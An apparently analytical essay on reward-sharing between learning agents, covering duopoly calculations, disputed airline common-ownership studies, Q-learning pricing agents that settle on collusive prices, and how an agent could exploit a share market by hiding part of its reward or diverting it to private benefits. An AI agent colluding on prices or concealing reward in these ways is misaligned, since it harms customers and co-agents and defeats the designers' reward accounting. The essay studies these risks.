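Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. They produce quantities q₁ and q₂, which add up to Q, and the price is 1 − Q. Each firm's reward is its profit, which is the quantity it sells times the price. Customers benefit too, because most of them would have paid more than the price. This benefit, called consumer surplus, equals Q²/2 here.

If the firms swap equal proportions of their profits and each has a retained share of s, firm 1 receives

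(1 − Q) × (s q₁ + (1 − s) q₂)

If firm 1 sells slightly more, it gains s times the price on each extra unit. But the extra output also lowers the price of everything both firms sell, so firm 1 loses s q₁ + (1 − s) q₂ per extra unit. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, and each firm produces s/(1 + 2s).

| Retained share | Output per firm | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
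|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shares) | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 2/3 | 2/7 | 0.429 | 0.245 | 0.163 | 0.408 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

When the two firms swap a third of their shares, which is the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, their joint profit rises by 0.023, but their customers lose 0.059, or 2.6 times as much. If they swap half, their combined output is exactly what a monopolist would produce.

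These are the same equations as in Apt and Schäfer's tragedy of the commons, where exchanging shares raised welfare. The only difference is that the duopoly has customers. If a firm without shares produces slightly more than 1/3, the lower price costs its rival 1/3 for each extra unit but saves customers 2/3. A share makes the firm take account of its rival's loss but not of the customers' gain.

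Whether reward shares serve the common interest therefore depends on what happens to the reward that selfish agents lose. In Cleanup, when nobody cleans the river, the apples never grow, so nobody gets them. In the duopoly, the profit that firms lose by competing goes to their customers, who gain more than the firms lose. A designer who looks only at the agents' total reward can't tell these cases apart, because reward shares raise the total in both.

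One solution would be to include the customers in the transfer matrix. If the customers were treated as one agent, and they and the two firms each received a third of the total surplus, the firms would expand output until the price reached zero, which is the efficient price when production costs nothing. But customers don't usually have a measured reward to trade, and if there are many small customers, each might leave it to the others to make the deal.

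### Common owners of competing airlines

Economists have long worried about shareholdings that link competitors. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, adapted standard merger analysis to firms that own part of a rival. They distinguish a financial interest in the rival's profit from control over its decisions. Control combined with a small financial interest can harm customers more than a full merger, because the owner can raise the rival's price to drive buyers to its own product. A reward share gives no control, so only the effect of the financial interest applies.

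Common ownership is a related arrangement in which the same outside investors hold shares in several competitors. If a company's managers act for such investors, they should give some weight to competitors' profits. In the duopoly with reward shares, a firm gives its rival's profit a weight of (1 − s)/s relative to its own, which is 1/2 when each firm swaps a third of its reward for a third of the other's.

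Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, studied US airlines, treating each route as a separate market. A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. They added a term for common ownership, which multiplies the market shares of each pair of airlines on a route by the weight that one should give the other's profit. This term was ten times larger than the increase in concentration that US antitrust authorities presume is likely to enhance market power. When the term rose on a route, ticket prices tended to rise too.

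Their working paper, *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership* (2017), estimates that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than under separate ownership. A second test used the purchase of Barclays Global Investors by the asset manager BlackRock in 2009. Airline shares made up only a small part of the two firms' portfolios, so expected changes in fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal. This test put the effect of common ownership at 10 to 12 per cent, and estimated that the purchase itself raised average fares by about half a per cent. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, which counts against the explanation that investors had bought into routes with growing demand.

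Azar and colleagues think managers can compete less without investors telling them to. Large, diversified owners may just not press for tougher competition, which lets managers settle for high margins.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone dispute the finding in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). Because the measure combines market shares with ownership, either could produce the correlation with fares. They summarise their tests in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022). The correlation remained large when they replaced the real ownership data with placebo data, but disappeared when they kept the real ownership data and used placebo market shares instead.

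Dennis and colleagues also question how much control the investors had. The original study measured control by voting rights, and the correlation became statistically insignificant when they instead assumed that investors exerted control by other means, such as threatening to sell. At least one major airline was under bankruptcy protection in half of the quarters studied. The correlation weakened considerably when they assumed that shareholders of bankrupt airlines lost either their control or their claim on profits.

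In reply, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry"*, argue that the test with placebo market shares is invalid because airlines enter and leave routes. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves. The placebo sets the departing airline's share to zero but keeps the other's at 50 per cent, so the measure of common ownership falls to zero although no investor has bought or sold anything. Fares may well rise, however, because the route now has a monopoly. Such cases would hide a positive link between ownership and fares. Using only airlines present in two successive quarters, Azar and colleagues found a stronger positive link than in their original analysis.

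The reply seems right about this flaw, but it doesn't settle the question. Correcting the placebo doesn't affect the objections about control and bankruptcy, and Azar and colleagues themselves say that the original correlation across routes doesn't establish causation.

Much of this dispute is about whether the investors' interests influence the people who set fares. Reward shares remove that doubt, because the agent that sets the price also trains on the dividend. The effect in the duopoly is therefore more likely to appear among learning agents that hold shares than among airlines with common owners.

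### Pricing agents that learn to charge more

Learning agents can also reach high prices without shares. In the best-known experiment, by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), two firms repeatedly choose from 15 prices, and each trains a Q-learner that sees only both firms' prices from the previous round. The equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.93. The learners settled well above the equilibrium price. When the experimenters forced one firm to undercut for a single round, the other lowered its price too, and then both prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish undercutting.

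Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this with 1,024 pairs. Prices ended up about two-thirds of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price, and the response to undercutting appeared again. But further tests, with learning switched off, suggest that it was not punishment:

- The other firm also lowered its price when the experimenters forced a price *increase*, which does it no harm.
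- In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.
- 77 per cent of agents quickly undercut a scripted opponent that would otherwise have kept its price high.
- When agents from different pairs played each other, prices fell to only 13 per cent of the way to the monopoly price.

A single round of undercutting was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best possible plan against the partner's fixed policy would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The agents had stopped exploring before they found such plans. In five pairs trained more like the original ones, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent.

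*Learning to Charge More* (2025) similarly explains that Q-learning firms never learn the value of undercutting their rivals. The evidence about real markets is weaker. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude, and finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that a firm could lose substantial amounts of money during the training phase.

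As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of reward shares in a learned pricing game. Theory suggests these shares would affect prices in two ways.

Swapping shares has a smaller effect on collusion that relies on punishment. Suppose the two firms in the earlier duopoly agree to produce 1/4 each, and return to the one-round equilibrium for good if either breaks the agreement. A swap of a third makes cheating less profitable, but it also makes the punishment milder, because it raises profits in the one-round equilibrium. The lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds therefore falls only from 0.53 to 0.51.

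The larger effect is on the one-round equilibrium. In Calvano and colleagues' game, if the two firms swapped a third of their shares, the equilibrium price would rise from 1.47 to about 1.71, more than halfway to the monopoly price. The agents in the 2026 study overlooked profitable ways to undercut, which more exploration might have revealed. With the swap, neither firm could gain by undercutting 1.71 as long as the other charged that price. The high price should also survive a change of partner if the new partner held the same shares.

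In some markets, a tiny share in a competitor's rewards would be enough to remove the gain from undercutting it. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2021) studies Q-learning dealers that quote spreads, the margins they charge investors for trading. In one example, two dealers each choose a spread of 0.41 or 0.80. The lower quote wins the order, and equal quotes split it. Each dealer earns 0.40 if both choose the high spread and 0.205 if both choose the low one. If only one chooses the low spread, it earns 0.41, just 0.01 more than if both had chosen the high one, and the other earns nothing.

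This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation nearly doubles what investors pay. A dealer that undercuts a rival quoting the high spread gains only 0.01 and costs the rival 0.40, so a swap of 2.5 per cent would make undercutting unprofitable. Both dealers quoting the low spread would still be an equilibrium. Han found that, even without shares, learners that favour the high spread at first may stay there. He also proved that adding dealers does not necessarily bring spreads down to the lowest level.

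### Who gets the gains

Even when nobody outside the group loses, a higher total reward can leave some members worse off. Suppose two agents need the same machine and only one can finish its task. The urgent task is worth 5 and the minor one is worth 1. If chance decides who gets the machine, the agents average 2.5 and 0.5. If the agent with the minor task always gives way, the total rises from 3 to 5, and how they divide it depends on the share it holds in the urgent agent's reward:

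| Share held by the agent with the minor task | Urgent agent receives | Other agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 50 per cent | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 60 per cent | 2.00 | 3.00 |

At 60 per cent, the urgent agent does worse than if chance decided. It wouldn't accept such a share if it could predict this result, but an untrained learner might.

Similarly, in Smartfactory, Schmid and colleagues' game of agents competing for machines, higher dividends gave agents with low-priority tasks a larger part of the total reward. This is partly fair compensation, since these agents lose by waiting. They report that the markets increased individual agents' returns as well as the total. But their results for each dividend level group agents by priority, so we can't tell from them whether any particular agent lost.

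The one-for-one swaps that Kölle and colleagues used also redistribute reward when agents earn different amounts. If one agent earns 10 and another earns 2, a 40 per cent swap leaves them with 6.8 and 5.2. The first agent gains overall only if the swap changes the other's behaviour enough to make up for the 3.2 it gives up. This problem could not show up in their Prisoner's Dilemma, because both agents earned the same whenever they made the same choice.

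### Exploiting a share market

Kölle and colleagues say one advantage of their approach is that agents have "no clear strategy" for misusing the market to exploit others. They relate this to research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward, and suggest that a share market could be a step towards safe applications.

Their experiments could hardly have revealed such strategies, because the environment measures every reward and pays every dividend. The examples below are calculations, and nobody seems to have observed these behaviours in a share market.

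An agent could hide part of its reward. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 added to every payoff, and suppose the agents have swapped 40 per cent. If both are honest, they cooperate and receive 2 each. If agent 1 always hides a fifth of its reward, agent 2's claim is really worth only 32 per cent. That is still enough to make agent 2 cooperate, so agent 1 can go on taking the extra reward every round. But if both hide a fifth, neither has enough reason to cooperate, and both fall back to 1. The table gives the row agent's reward:

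| | Other is honest | Other hides a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is honest** | 2 | 1.84 |
| **Agent hides a fifth** | 2.16 | 1 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which each agent wants to be the only one that cheats, so the shares have replaced one social dilemma with another. A 50 per cent swap would keep both agents cooperating even if both hid a fifth, but each would also gain more by hiding.

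An agent could also choose rewards that its shareholders have no claim on. With a retained share of 0.6, it would give up a reward of 1 for any private benefit worth more than 0.6 to it. At the retained share that Willis and colleagues measured in Commons Harvest, this threshold falls to 0.29. Hiding a reward only moves it from one agent to another if both keep cooperating, but switching to a private benefit can destroy most of the reward's value. The larger the shareholders' stake, the more value an agent will sacrifice in this way. Shareholders also cannot collect debts that lapse at the end of an episode, as some do in Schmid and colleagues' market.

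Two honest agents could still harm a third. Suppose agent 1 can help either agent 2, which would gain 2, or agent 3, which would gain 5. Helping costs agent 1 nothing, and it holds 10 per cent of each agent's reward. It helps agent 3, because its dividend is 0.5 instead of 0.2. If it then raises its share in agent 2 to 30 per cent, helping agent 2 pays it 0.6, so it switches:

| | Agent 1 helps agent 3 | Agent 1 helps agent 2 |
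|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Agent 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 |

Agents 1 and 2 gain 1.5 between them, so they have good reason to make this trade. Agent 3 loses 4.5 and has no say in it. Schmid and colleagues' argument for voluntary exchange requires that a trade not harm outsiders, so it doesn't cover this one.

The problem wouldn't arise if agent 1 had to hold equal shares in both agents, because it would then always help the one that gained more. But equal shares throughout a large group make credit assignment difficult again, and this difficulty probably produced the lazy agents in Willis and colleagues' experiments. The simulated election in *D3C* shows that learned shares can concentrate within a faction, although this alone doesn't show that the rivals were worse off.
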